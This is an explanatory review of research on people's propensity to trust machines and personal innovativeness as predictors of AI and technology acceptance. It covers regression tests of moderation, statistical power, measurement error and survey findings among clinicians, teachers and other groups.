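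The participants came from a British online panel and answered in three rounds between July and September 2021. The first round measured personality, and the second measured the two propensities. In the third, participants rated two robots after watching videos of them, each under a minute long. Of the 815 people who finished, Scholz and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks, rushed or ticked the same answer throughout. The remaining 669 had an average age of about 51.

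The propensities to trust people and to trust machines had a latent correlation of .45, which is comparable to a corrected correlation because the statistical model removes random error. They therefore share about 20 per cent of their variance. This supports the third premise. A person who trusts people is somewhat more likely to trust machines, but knowing that someone trusts people isn't enough to conclude that they trust machines.

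Within each version, however, the four groups of items were strongly correlated, typically at .78 for machines and .76 for people. Scholz and colleagues concluded that a single general score represents each propensity best. This implies that people like Ben, who have little faith but a trusting stance, are fairly rare. In 2002, McKnight and colleagues had found weaker correlations between the parts, possibly because their competence items were about professionals and the others were about people in general.

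Because the items overlapped so much, Scholz and colleagues could shorten the scale with little loss. A 14-item version correlated at .96 with the general score from all 47 items, and a 6-item version correlated at .92. The 14-item version also fitted well in a separate sample, while the 6-item version slightly exceeded one of the limits for misfit. Both versions include reverse-worded items.

The machine version predicted better than the human version how trustworthy people found the two robots and whether they intended to use them. Scholz and colleagues also calculated how much variance the machine version explained beyond other traits. The ranges cover the robot ratings and the trust game described below.

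| Trait already in the model | Variance that the machine scale added |
|---|---|
| Propensity to trust people | 1 to 17 percentage points |
| Affinity for technology | 1 to 8 |
| Six broad personality traits | 1 to 10 |
| Tendency to pursue one's own gain at others' cost | 3 to 21 |

A gain of 17 points is large for a personality questionnaire and a gain of 1 point is negligible, so the scale's usefulness depends heavily on the outcome.

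Some of the advantage may also come from similar wording. The item pool drew partly on scales that measure trust in one particular system, and Scholz and colleagues used one such scale, by Jian and colleagues, to measure trust in the robots. It includes the statement "The system has integrity". Someone who has agreed that automated systems in general have integrity will probably agree that this robot does too, whereas the human version of the item does not overlap with the robot scale in this way. According to the expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the robot scale's developers tested single words but published full statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements before publication.

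The trust game comes closer to measuring behaviour. Participants imagined that they had £10 and could send any part of it to a stranger or to an unfamiliar robot. The receiver would get three times that amount and could send some back. A participant who sent all £10 would give the receiver £30. The receiver could then return half, leaving both with £15, or keep it all.

Scholz and colleagues expected the machine version to be the better predictor of how much people sent to the robot, and the human version to be the better predictor for the stranger. Both versions predicted how much people sent, but neither was better for either partner. The design of the game may explain this, since a robot has no obvious use for £30 and participants had no picture of it. Scholz and colleagues suggest that imagined partners, which work well in studies of trust between people, may not suit a comparison with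 machines. Still, the machine version had an advantage in this study only when people filled in another questionnaire about robots.

The evidence for the second premise, stability, was stronger. Some of the participants completed the scale again in August 2022, about a year later, and Scholz and colleagues found the trait about as stable as agreeableness, one of the broad personality traits. Stability here means that people kept roughly the same rank order, so the result would have been identical if everyone had become more trusting by the same amount. The second round took place three months before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the order holds when people suddenly get to know a new kind of machine.

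### Is it only a liking for technology?

In a study by Scholz and colleagues, people with a high affinity for technology scored higher on the propensity to trust machines, but not on the propensity to trust people. The machine scale still predicted reactions to the robots after the researchers controlled for this affinity, so it measures more than an interest in technology.

People can be interested in technology without thinking well of it, though. An engineer may spend every evening with computers and still think that most software is badly made. A stricter test would also measure how favourably people regard technology, for example with the optimism part of the Technology Readiness Index, to check whether the propensity scale still contributes anything.

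The answers about benevolence and integrity don't settle the question either. Participants answered these items, and their answers fitted the general pattern, but when Scholz and colleagues asked them directly, they considered about 35 per cent of the items impossible to answer for machines. Scholz and colleagues think that people attribute human qualities to machines automatically and deny it on reflection. It is equally possible that people who couldn't judge a machine's goodwill used their overall opinion of machines instead, as the sceptic would expect.

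Close agreement between the items about machines does not prove that PTT-A measures only a general attitude towards them. The items about people agreed almost as closely, and trusting people is more than liking them. PTT-A most plausibly measures a favourable expectation about machines that includes a readiness to rely on them. Researchers have yet to show how much the readiness adds to the expectation.

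### Gullibility, risk and the belief in perfect machines

Trust propensity is a person's general inclination to trust, which is easy to confuse with trust in one system. Someone can be inclined to trust machines and still distrust a particular loan program after seeing it reject a customer over a typing error. Researchers often call the general inclination dispositional trust and trust based on experience learned trust. A question about "this software" measures learned trust, even if the questionnaire has "propensity" in its title.

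Gullibility means continuing to trust when the evidence is against it. A person can be very trusting at first without being gullible, if she changes her mind at the first serious error, although Mayer and colleagues treat "blind trust" as the extreme end of propensity. Patent and Searle allow for this change of mind by defining propensity as expecting others to be reliable "unless proven otherwise". They found that only a few scales reflect that condition. On most of them, someone who trusts until the first error can get the same score as someone who would overlook ten. Patent and Searle also describe propensity as a filter that makes trusting people less responsive to unfavourable information, so propensity and gullibility may be connected in practice.

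A person can tolerate risk without trusting anyone, for example when betting wages on roulette. Mayer and colleagues regard trust propensity as stable, whereas in one influential account they discuss, the tendency to take risks depends partly on the situation and on how earlier risks turned out. The distinction is somewhat less clear in PTT-A, whose definition of trusting stance includes accepting risk and uncertainty. To separate the two traits, a study would need to measure risk tolerance as well.

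*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) examines the belief that automation is nearly perfect. This belief concerns how often machines fail, whereas trust propensity is a willingness to rely on them. A loan officer might expect her software to get one case in twenty wrong and still rely on it because she gets more wrong herself. A colleague who expects no errors may be just as willing to rely on it at first, but the first error would contradict only the colleague's belief.

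### Trying a system and trusting it

An innovative person can try a chatbot without relying on it, for instance by asking questions she already knows the answers to. She can also rely on a machine that isn't new, such as a lift. In their 2002 study of online sellers, McKnight and colleagues treated personal innovativeness as a variable separate from the disposition to trust.

Personal innovativeness and trust propensity may be correlated. Affinity for technology, which is similar to innovativeness, was related to the propensity to trust machines in the PTT-A study. People who try many systems also gain more experience of machines, which could make them more or less trusting, depending on how well the machines work. Researchers who measure only one of the traits may therefore attribute to it an effect of the other.

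A person can be high in personal innovativeness and low in trust propensity, or the reverse. Carla, a loan officer, installs the loan software on the day it comes out but recalculates every score by hand. Her colleague David waits until everyone else in the office has used it for two years, then follows every recommendation.

Carla's checking doesn't prove that she distrusts machines. The bank may hold her responsible for every bad loan. She may also enjoy finding out how the software works, in which case the checking is part of her innovativeness. Or she may believe that people ought to monitor machines, however good they are. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a survey of 475 people, found that attitudes to monitoring automation were distinct from trust propensity. Those attitudes correlated at −.42 with how complacent people would be in imagined situations. To learn about Carla's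 propensity, a researcher would have to ask what she expects of machines in general. Inferring it from her checking would repeat the mistake of defining innovators by when they adopt something.

David looks like the opposite, with little innovativeness and a great deal of trust, but his trust may not reflect a high trust propensity. Trust propensity concerns trust before there is evidence, and by the time he starts he has heard about his colleagues' two years of experience with the system. He may have waited because he is wary of machines, then concluded from their experience that this one was reliable. He would still be wrong to follow every recommendation, but his mistake would be giving too much weight to a good record. A researcher would learn more from his reaction to a system that nobody in the office has used. If he trusted that one at once too, his propensity would be high, and his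 late start would need another explanation, such as a lack of interest in software.

Which officer ranks higher also depends on the outcome a study measures. Carla ranks higher if the outcome is how soon people start using the software, and David does if it is the share of recommendations they follow.

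## How to test whether a trait moderates acceptance

A trait moderates acceptance if it changes how much people's beliefs about a system, such as how useful it is, affect whether they accept it. Suppose Carla started using new loan software on its first day, and David follows every recommendation it makes. Neither fact shows how much the software's usefulness matters to them. Carla, for example, might have started using it even if it had looked useless.

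### The claim and its two possible signs

For personal innovativeness and usefulness, the claim has three premises:

1. People differ in innovativeness, and the differences are fairly stable.
2. The same belief about usefulness has a different weight with innovative people than with others.
3. This difference is more than a higher starting level.

A trait must be stable for a score from a March questionnaire to explain what people do in June. If innovative officers differ from their colleagues only in their starting level of acceptance, making the software more useful will raise acceptance equally in both groups.

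Agarwal and Prasad hypothesized in *A Conceptual and Operational Definition of Personal Innovativeness* that the trait moderates both how strongly different influences shape people's perceptions of a technology and how strongly those perceptions affect what people do. For instance, if Ana is more innovative than Ben, a colleague's praise for a piece of software might improve her opinion of it more than his, and a good opinion might do more to make her use it.

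In theory, personal innovativeness could either strengthen or weaken the effect of perceived usefulness on intention to use a system. An innovative officer may act on a good impression at once, while a cautious colleague with the same impression waits to see how others get on, so usefulness matters more to the innovative officer. But she may also try the software out of curiosity even if it looks useless, while her colleague needs convincing, so usefulness matters less to her. Because one of these explanations fits almost any result, a test is more convincing if the researchers predict the sign of the interaction before they see the data.

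### The equation

The usual test is a regression with a product term. For each respondent, the researcher multiplies the usefulness score by the trait score and adds the result as a third predictor:

> intention = b0 + b1(usefulness) + b2(trait) + b3(usefulness × trait)

Rearranging the terms makes the link to the premises clearer:

> intention = [b0 + b2(trait)] + [b1 + b3(trait)] × usefulness

The first bracket is the starting level of intention, and the second is the slope, or how much intention rises with usefulness. A trait that only raises acceptance has a positive b2 and a b3 of zero, while a trait that moderates the effect of usefulness has a nonzero b3, whatever b2 is.

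Suppose all scores are standardized, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Usefulness and the trait correlate at .30, b1 is .50, b2 is .20 and b3 is .08. These values are invented but not unusual for an acceptance survey. The table leaves out b0, which shifts all the predictions equally.

| Trait score | Slope of usefulness | Predicted intention if usefulness is low (−1) | Predicted intention if usefulness is high (+1) |
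|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | .42 | −.62 | .22 |
| 0 | .50 | −.50 | .50 |
| +1 | .58 | −.38 | .78 |

Innovative officers are keener in both columns, but their lead is .24 where the software seems useless and .56 where it seems useful.

The equation doesn't determine which variable is the moderator, since the same .08 also means that innovativeness has a slope of .28 among people who find the software useful and .12 among those who don't. Only theory can justify calling the trait the moderator, and *Does Raising Type 1 Error Rate Improve Power to Detect Interactions* points out that researchers have to make that choice in advance.

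With raw scores from 1 to 7, b1 is the slope for someone whose trait score is 0, a score nobody can have. Subtracting the average from each score first makes b1 the slope for someone with an average trait score. Researchers also worry that the product correlates so strongly with its two components that the estimates become unstable. *Seven Deadly Myths of Testing Moderation* (Edwards, 2008) lists this concern as a myth. Subtracting the averages usually lowers that correlation, but it does not change b3 or its significance.

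A single product term can detect only a slope that changes steadily with the trait. For the invented trust ratings in the previous section, the product term would be zero, even though propensity made a clear difference when the information about the manager was mixed. Testing Mayer and colleagues' idea would require an equation that allows curves.

### How many people it takes

In the worked example, usefulness and the trait together explain 35 per cent of the variance in intention. If both are normally distributed, their product has a variance of 1 + .30² = 1.09, and including it raises the explained variance by .08² × 1.09 = .007, or 0.7 percentage points.

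A bank might well care about this effect, small as it sounds, because the slope in the table is 38 per cent steeper for innovative officers than for their least innovative colleagues. An interaction can be large enough to matter and still be very hard to detect.

Statistical power is the chance that a study gets a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. Reaching that for the interaction here takes about 725 people, compared with about 140 for the trait's own effect. A survey of 300 people would have about a 44 per cent chance of detecting the interaction.

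Any significant result with the right sign from the survey of 300 would also exaggerate the effect, because the true value is .08 and only an estimate of about .09 or more would be significant in a sample of that size. A researcher who planned a follow-up study around such an estimate would recruit too few people.

The required sample size also depends on the rest of the model. Baranger (2019), in *Interaction analyses*, simulated an interaction coefficient of .087 with predictors that correlated at .50, and reached 80 per cent power with about 500 people. An example for the same author's software on CRAN, the R package repository, gives 81 per cent power with 350 people, but it assumes a much larger interaction that explains about 2 per cent of the variance. Sommet, Weissman and colleagues (2023) note that interactions are often modest and that their expected size depends on their shape.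 An interaction in which a belief matters somewhat more to one group, as here, is harder to detect than one in which the belief has opposite effects in the two groups.

*When self-control is no longer a protective factor*, a recent survey of attitudes towards AI among people in aviation, shows how small an interaction an ordinary sample can detect. The survey had 289 participants, and its main interaction was significant, adding 1.8 points of explained variance. The paper puts the power to detect an effect of that size at about 70 per cent. But this calculation uses the study's own observed effect, which *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a consensus study on clinical trials, advises researchers never to do. A significant result will always seem to have had reasonable power if the observed effect is assumed to be the true one. More usefully,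 the paper also reports that the study had 80 per cent power to detect an interaction that added at least 2.3 points. The interaction in the worked example is less than a third of that size.

For the same reason, a null result from a small survey is weak evidence against moderation. The consensus study recommends choosing in advance the smallest moderator effect that would matter in practice. If a study had high power to detect an effect of that size and found none, any moderation is probably too small to matter.

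### Measurement error in a product

All these numbers describe the relations between the scores. If the values in the example instead describe people's real beliefs and traits, the questionnaires will make the interaction look smaller, because multiplying two imperfect scores compounds their errors. Busemeyer and Jones (1983), in *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules*, use this formula for scores with their averages subtracted:

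> reliability of the product = (reliability of usefulness × reliability of the trait + r²) ÷ (1 + r²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two scales' scores. If two scales each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .30, the reliability of their product term is (.64 + .09) ÷ 1.09, or about .67. A researcher would consider a reliability of .80 good but would hesitate to publish a scale with a reliability of .67.

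Busemeyer and Jones show that the variance the product term adds shrinks in the same proportion. In the example, it drops from 0.7 points to just under half a point, and a study then needs about 1,200 people for 80 per cent power.

Better scales only partly solve the problem. Pieters et al. (2022), in *Six methods for latent moderation analysis in marketing research*, found a mean reliability of .87 in the marketing studies they examined, which by the same formula gives a reliability of about .78 for the product term. They also compared methods that model the measurement error. Such methods can correct the downward bias in the estimate of b3, but they can't restore the information lost to error, so the corrected estimate is larger but less certain. They also need a good estimate of each scale's reliability. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), which covers 889 datasets,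 recommends measuring reliability in each study because features of the design predict it poorly.

### Four ways to go wrong

**Splitting the sample at the median.** Researchers sometimes compare the more innovative half of respondents with the less innovative half. If the median is 5, this treats someone who scores 5.1 like someone who scores 7 and unlike someone who scores 4.9. In the worked example, splitting the trait raises the sample needed for 80 per cent power from 725 to about 1,200, as much as the measurement error did. Which half someone falls in also depends on who else took part. An officer in the innovative half at her bank could be in the other half in a survey of software engineers. The slopes in the table above come from an equation that uses everyone's full score and only then calculates the slope for particular values.

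Comparing which effects are significant in each group doesn't test whether the effects differ. Suppose usefulness and intention correlated at .20 both among Yi and Fiedler's 49 innovative adopters and among their 221 early-majority respondents. Only the correlation in the larger group would be significant, and a careless researcher would report that usefulness matters only to the early majority, although there is no moderation. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* makes the same point about two columns of its own results. The researcher has to test the difference itself, which b3 does.

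The limits of a response scale can be mistaken for an interaction. Suppose a useful feature raises everyone's real willingness to use the software by 2 points, and the scale ends at 7. A cautious officer goes from 3 to 5. An innovative officer starts at 6 and would go to 8, but she can only answer 7, so usefulness seems to matter half as much to her. The same pattern would appear if innovative people did not need a good impression of the software to accept it. When usefulness and the trait both raise intention, a ceiling looks like a negative interaction, and a floor at the bottom of the scale looks like a positive one.

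In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) simulated data with a floor thousands of times, with no true interaction. Ordinary regression often found one, even when the floor affected relatively few answers. Larger samples made these false findings more likely, because more data make a biased estimate look more certain. Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an officer followed a recommendation, cause the same problem if nearly all of them are the same.

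Domingue and colleagues recommend a model that suits the outcome. A Tobit model treats the top answer as "7 or more", and a logistic model is for yes-or-no outcomes. Both gave the correct rate of false positives in their simulations. Scales with unequal steps are harder to deal with, for example if going from 6 to 7 takes much more enthusiasm than going from 4 to 5. Domingue and colleagues suggest considering a model that uses only the order of the answers, but they see no general way to detect and fix the problem.

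This objection does not apply when usefulness raises intention in one group and lowers it in the other. As Busemeyer and Jones explain, no stretching of the scale can make those two slopes parallel. The interaction in the worked example is not of this kind, because the slope of usefulness would turn negative only for someone more than six standard deviations below average on the trait.

A nonlinear effect of usefulness can also look like moderation. For example, usefulness may make little difference to anyone until it is fairly high, and innovative people may tend to rate systems as more useful. More of them would then be on the steep part of the curve, and the product term would make it look as if their innovativeness caused the steepness. *Specification issues in nonlinear SEM* (Rdz-Navarro and Yang-Wallentin, 2020) shows that methods that model measurement error also have this problem.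 One remedy is to add the squares of usefulness and the trait to the equation. *Should Moderated Regressions Include or Exclude Quadratic Terms?* (2024) advises reporting results both with and without the squared terms.

UTAUT has four main beliefs, so a survey that measures two traits can test eight interactions between a trait and a belief. If none of these interactions exists and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is 34 per cent. Adding a second outcome, such as trust, doubles the number of tests and raises the chance to 56 per cent. If a paper reports only the significant result, readers cannot tell how many interactions were tested.

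This may help to explain an odd pattern in research on organizations. Murphy and Russell (2017), in *Mend It or End It*, call the record of moderator studies very discouraging, with too little power and effects that are usually extremely small. With honest testing, low power should produce mostly null results. Yet researchers often report support for their moderation hypotheses, according to surveys of the literature described in *Honey, Who Shrunk the Standard Errors in my Moderated Multiple Regression?* (2026). That paper attributes the pattern to missing squared terms, but selective reporting would also produce it.

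Domingue and colleagues describe a vast genetics literature on how single genes interact with people's environments, and say researchers now regard its findings as almost entirely false positives. To guard against false positives in acceptance research, a team can register, before collecting data, the one path it expects the trait to moderate and the expected sign of that interaction. It can then report every interaction it tested.

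### When every answer comes from one questionnaire

Most acceptance surveys ask the same person about the trait, the belief and the intention in one sitting. Someone who is in a good mood or tends to agree with survey statements will give higher answers to all three. Researchers call the resulting shared variation common method variance.

Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023), in *Common Method Bias*, averaged seven analyses of published data and found that the method of measurement accounted for 24 per cent of the variance in answers, while the trait or attitude being measured accounted for 41 per cent. They also compared correlations from 59 meta-analyses. For two favourable characteristics, such as job satisfaction and performance, the correlation was on average 1.65 times as large when one person rated both as when different people did. Some of that gap may not be bias, since other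 people know less about a person than she does herself.

Nobody else can report a person's intentions, so acceptance researchers can rarely use a second rater. They can instead measure the trait a few weeks before the intention. In the same review, correlations between favourable characteristics were 1.21 times as large when people answered everything at once as when they answered at separate times. One-sitting surveys therefore probably overestimate a trait's direct effect on intention somewhat, though Podsakoff and colleagues stress that measuring both in the same way can also make a relation look weaker.

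Researchers disagree about how common method variance affects interactions. Siemsen, Roth and Oliveira (2010), in *Common method bias in regression models with linear, quadratic, and interaction effects*, showed that in their models shared method variance can hide an interaction but cannot create one. Researchers often cite this result to defend a significant product term. If a habit of agreeing adds the same half point to every answer, it shifts everyone's scores but doesn't make the slope depend on the trait. *Interaction Effects May Indeed Be Artifacts of Common Method Variance* (2026) rejects the general claim. The claim can fail, for example, when answers are near the top of a seven-point scale, because a habit of agreeing can't add half a point to a 7 and so no longer affects all answers equally. Researchers shouldn't rely on the 2010 result when a survey has many such answers.

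### What an experiment adds

Even a large survey with perfect scales can't rule out that people's intention to use an AI system shapes how useful they think it is, rather than the reverse. If this effect is stronger in people who like new technology, the survey will show an interaction between innovativeness and perceived usefulness even if perceived usefulness has no effect on intention.

An experiment avoids this by randomizing a feature of the system. The bank could measure every officer's trust propensity in March, then in June show a randomly chosen half of the officers the score with an explanation and the other half the score alone. The equation stays the same, except that the explanation (1 if shown, 0 if not) replaces usefulness. Because the explanation was assigned at random, a difference in acceptance between the two halves that is larger than chance would produce is an effect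 of the explanation.

Randomizing also reduces the measurement problem, because the researcher knows without error whether an officer saw an explanation. According to *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026), the interaction coefficient then shrinks only by a factor equal to the trait's reliability. With a reliability of .80, the added variance drops to 80 per cent of its true size, compared with 67 per cent in the survey.

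This holds only if the error in the trait scores is unrelated to what people saw, so the timing of the trait questionnaire matters. Officers who fill it in just after reading a clear explanation may rate machines in general as more trustworthy. The explanation has then changed the supposed moderator, and the bias can go in either direction.

Experiments that test moderation also need large samples. *Evaluating Effect Moderators in Cognitive Versus Behavioral Based CBT-Modules and Sequences*, a report on a trial to prevent depression in adolescents, cites the rule that testing moderation takes four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect. The rule applies when the moderator divides people into two equal groups and the effect differs between them by as much as the overall effect. If the difference is half as large, the study needs sixteen times the sample, so an experiment that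 needs 200 people to show that explanations work would need 3,200 to show that they work better for trusting people.

| Conclusion | Survey on one occasion | Experiment with the trait measured beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The belief or feature raises acceptance | Not established | Established for the feature |
| Its relation to acceptance differs with the trait | Yes, as a correlation | Yes, as a difference in effects |
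| The trait causes that difference | Not established | Not established |

The experiment tests a slightly different claim from the survey because it randomizes a feature rather than a belief. If explanations raise acceptance more among innovative officers, they may have improved those officers' opinion of the software more, or they may have improved all officers' opinions equally but opinion had more effect on acceptance among the innovative ones. Agarwal and Prasad proposed both kinds of moderation, and telling them apart requires measuring opinions as well as acceptance.

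The last row of the table is the same for both designs because nobody randomizes a trait. Innovative officers may also be younger, and perhaps explanations work better for younger people regardless of innovativeness. Adding age to the equation doesn't solve this, because it only lets acceptance start at a different level for each age. The equation also needs the product of age and explanation. Bansak (2017), in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, explains that such extra products can remove the influence of other characteristics from the interaction of interest. But they work only for characteristics the researchers measured.

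How much it matters whether the trait is a cause depends on what the bank wants to do. If it is deciding which officers should see explanations, it only needs to know which officers they work for, and it can learn that from the experiment. If it plans to send everyone on a course to make them more innovative, hoping that explanations will then work better, it is assuming that innovativeness itself affects how well explanations work. To test that plan, the bank would also have to randomize who takes the course. Even then, officers might respond differently because the course taught them about the software, not because it made them more innovative.

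## Evidence on personal innovativeness and AI adoption

Acceptance researchers first treated personal innovativeness as a moderator, but most later evidence fits a simpler role. Innovative people tend to think better of a new system, and people who think better of a system report stronger intentions to use it. Recent surveys about AI mostly test this role, and their findings are more consistent than their coefficients suggest.

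### From moderator to antecedent

Suppose Ana is more innovative than Ben and has a stronger intention to use the loan software. If innovativeness is an antecedent of usefulness, Ana might rate the software 6 out of 7 for usefulness and Ben 4. Each point of usefulness adds 0.5 points of intention for both of them, so Ana's intention is one point higher. If innovativeness is a moderator, both might rate the software 5, but each point adds 0.6 points of intention for Ana and 0.4 for Ben, so Ana's intention is again one point higher.

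The bank would have to respond differently in each case. In the first, it could close the gap by convincing Ben that the software is as useful as Ana thinks. In the second, Ben already agrees with her about the software, so further evidence of its usefulness would only widen the gap.

Agarwal and Prasad expected the second pattern. Their 1998 study of the World Wide Web tested whether personal innovativeness interacted with each of three perceptions in predicting intention to use the Web: how useful it seemed, how easy it seemed to use, and how compatible it was with the user's way of working. Later researchers usually cite the study as supporting only the interaction with compatibility. This support is modest, because three independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result even if no interaction exists.

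Other researchers agreed that the trait belonged in the model, but they soon tried it in different positions. According to Rosen, by 2005 they had modeled it as a moderator, as an antecedent of usefulness, ease of use, intention and confidence with computers, and even as a result of trust and playfulness.

*Understanding the role of individual innovativeness in the acceptance of IT-based innovations* compared two of these positions. In the moderator model, innovativeness changes how strongly usefulness, ease of use and compatibility affect intention. In the antecedent model, it affects those three beliefs. Yi, Fiedler and Park tested both models in surveys of online shopping and handheld computers, using Agarwal and Prasad's measure and their own each time. Both surveys supported the antecedent model. Because the settings and measures differ a good deal, this is better evidence than a single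 survey could provide.

It does not refute the moderator model, though, because Ana could find the software more useful than Ben does and also give its usefulness more weight. An interaction as small as the one in the previous section's worked example would also have been easy to miss. The chance of detecting it was about 56 per cent with the 412 people in the shopping survey and 34 per cent with the 222 healthcare professionals.

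If innovativeness works through beliefs, it should have little effect on intention once researchers hold those beliefs constant. Jackson, Yi and Park (2013), in *An empirical test of three mediation models*, examined this in a study of 196 hospital administrators in South Korea and their use of an online purchasing system. The first model came from innovation diffusion theory, which explains adoption by how people perceive the innovation. The second came from the theory of planned behaviour, which explains intentions by attitude, social pressure and a sense of control. The third combined the two.

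All three models showed complete mediation, meaning that innovativeness predicted intention only through the variables in between. However, a sample of 196 can easily miss a small direct effect, so the mediation may not be complete. If the trait does work entirely through beliefs, later studies that include those beliefs in the same equation should find a coefficient near zero for the trait, even if it matters a great deal.

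### A moderate correlation and a tiny coefficient

In a meta-analysis, Blut and colleagues pooled 96 correlations between innovativeness and intention to use a technology, from 27,415 people and many kinds of technology, and found a corrected correlation of .35. If both variables are normally distributed, about 61 per cent of people with above-median innovativeness also have above-median intention, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The corrected correlation between innovativeness and use was .36, from 20 samples with 4,828 people.

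The correlation between innovativeness and intention varies widely between studies. Its 80 per cent credibility interval, the estimated range of true correlations in 80 per cent of settings, runs from .03 to .67. At the lower end, 51 per cent of the more innovative people would have an above-median intention, and at the upper end 73 per cent would. Innovativeness therefore barely predicts intention for some technologies but predicts it quite well for others. The correlation was .43 for mobile technologies and .28 for the rest.

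The trait's contribution to prediction shrinks as other variables enter the equation:

| Variables considered together with innovativeness | Coefficient for intention | Coefficient for use |
|---|---|---|
| None (corrected correlation) | .35 | .36 |
| The UTAUT2 predictors | .11 | .26 |
| The same, plus compatibility and education | .03 | .18 |
| The same, plus cost | .02 (not significant) | .13 |

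The drop for intention is mostly due to compatibility. In the pooled data, innovativeness correlates at .51 with compatibility, and compatibility correlates at .66 with intention. If innovative people had stronger intentions only because they find technology more compatible with their lives, innovativeness and intention would correlate at .51 × .66, or .34. The actual correlation is .35, so compatibility can account for almost all of it.

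The formula for a regression with two predictors gives the same answer:

> coefficient of innovativeness = (.35 − .51 × .66) ÷ (1 − .51²) = .02

Compatibility alone thus reduces the coefficient to its value in the full model. Usefulness correlates at only .33 with innovativeness and reduces the coefficient less, to .16 when it replaces compatibility.

A coefficient of .02 is consistent with innovativeness affecting intention through compatibility. In that case, making people more innovative would still raise their intentions, and the correlation would be a better guide to the size of the effect than the coefficient. But the innovativeness and compatibility questionnaires may also partly measure the same thing. Compatibility includes how well a technology fits a person's habits, and someone who habitually tries new technology can say that almost any new technology fits. Adding compatibility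 to the equation would then control for part of the trait itself. The coefficient would be near zero in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The coefficient for innovativeness stays larger for use than for intention, partly because the equation for use has fewer predictors. It includes intention, available support and habit, but not usefulness or enjoyment, which leaves more variance for innovativeness to explain. Adding innovativeness to the UTAUT2 predictors raised the explained variance by 5.2 percentage points for use but only 0.9 for intention. Some innovative people may also start using a system out of curiosity, without first forming an intention that a questionnaire could measure.

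The coefficient of .13 in the full model is less trustworthy than the correlation of .36. Blut and colleagues built the model from correlations that came from different sets of studies, and some of its results are hard to believe. For instance, intention has a negative coefficient for use (−.17), although the two correlate at .50. The coefficients for the other predictors are probably not very accurate either.

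Blut and colleagues also found no significant change in the trait's effect over the years. They had expected it to weaken, because people have now dealt with so many technologies that a new one should require less daring. The correlation between a study's year and its effect size was .07 for intention and .02 for use. The result for intention is fairly informative, since it rests on 96 samples. The result for use rests on only 20, so a trend would have had to reach a correlation of nearly .4 to be significant, and the analysis could have missed a moderate decline.

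### Clinicians and AI decision support

The best summary of the evidence on AI covers software that helps clinicians with diagnosis or treatment. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Dingel, Kleine and colleagues, 2024) pooled 17 studies of health professionals and medical students. Five samples, totalling 843 people, had measured innovativeness. Innovativeness had a corrected correlation of .54 with intention to use the software, which would put about 68 per cent of the more innovative half above the median in intention.

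The .54 for clinical AI is well above the .35 for technology in general, and both figures are corrected, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Innovativeness could matter more for AI because clinicians have less experience to go on. But .54 is also within the range that Blut and colleagues found across older technologies, and five samples could easily fall in the upper part of that range by chance. Eleven of the 17 studies were from Asia, so the difference may also reflect where researchers have studied clinical AI.

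When Dingel and colleagues put innovativeness into an equation with four other predictors, its coefficient fell to .04 and was not significant:

| Predictor of intention | Coefficient | Share of the explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | .39 | 35% |
| Usefulness | .22 | 23% |
| Social influence | .19 | 20% |
| Ease of use | .05 | 12% |
| Innovativeness | .04 (not significant) | 10% |

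Innovativeness has a coefficient near zero but a tenth of the explained variance in the last column, because the two columns treat overlap between predictors differently. The shares in the last column come from a relative weight analysis, which divides the variance that several predictors explain jointly among all of them. Innovative clinicians tend to have stronger intentions, but their trust and other beliefs can account for this, which leaves innovativeness with almost no coefficient of its own. The relative weight analysis still assigns it part of the variance it shares with those predictors.

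Neither method can show whether innovativeness causes trust. A clinician who likes trying new software may trust an AI system because she has seen it work, or she may view AI favourably in general and so score high on both innovativeness and trust. This distinction hardly matters to a hospital that only wants to predict who will use the system. If it has already asked staff whether they trust the system and find it useful, also asking about innovativeness will barely improve the prediction.

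### Teachers, medical students, accountants and older people

Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover other groups and systems. At first sight their results conflict.

Arthur, Gyedu and colleagues (2026), in *What drives preservice teachers’ use of generative AI as instructional media?*, surveyed 783 trainee teachers at one university in Ghana and found that innovativeness had no significant effect on intention. Lone, Alshebami and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT adoption among medical students*, surveyed 243 students at one Saudi university and found a very strong effect. Naji, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Intention to use artificial intelligence among SME account executives*, surveyed 273 account executives in small and medium-sized firms in Malaysia and found a small effect. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating Elderly Individuals’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence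 (AI)-Powered Companion Robots*, surveyed 452 people aged 60 or over in China and tested whether innovativeness affects beliefs about the robots.

| Study | Sample | Path from innovativeness to | Result | Other predictors in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur and colleagues | 783 trainee teachers | Intention | .07, not significant | Eight, including trust, usefulness, enjoyment and habit |
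| Lone and colleagues | 243 medical students | Intention | .58 | Privacy concern, fear of technology, guilt |
| Naji and colleagues | 273 account executives | Intention | .14 | Nine, including usefulness, ease of use and confidence |
| Liu and colleagues | 452 older people | Usefulness | Positive, *t* = 4.06 | Optimism about technology |
| Liu and colleagues | 452 older people | Ease of use | Positive, *t* = 3.92 | Optimism, familiarity with the robots |

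The Ghanaian and Saudi students may be much alike, although their results look the furthest apart. Among the Ghanaian trainee teachers, innovativeness and intention correlated at .64, higher than the Saudi coefficient. The path coefficient shrank to .07 because the equation also contained trust, with a coefficient of .44, and seven other predictors. Lone and colleagues left out both trust and usefulness, and none of their three other predictors was significantly related to intention, so these did little to reduce the coefficient of innovativeness. It would probably have been much smaller if they had measured trust and usefulness.

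In the Saudi survey, innovativeness predicted intention better than privacy concern, fear of technology and guilt did, but that doesn't show that it matters more than people's opinions of ChatGPT. The survey is also weak evidence that those three worries are unimportant, because the sample consisted of students who answered a survey about ChatGPT they received through their WhatsApp groups.

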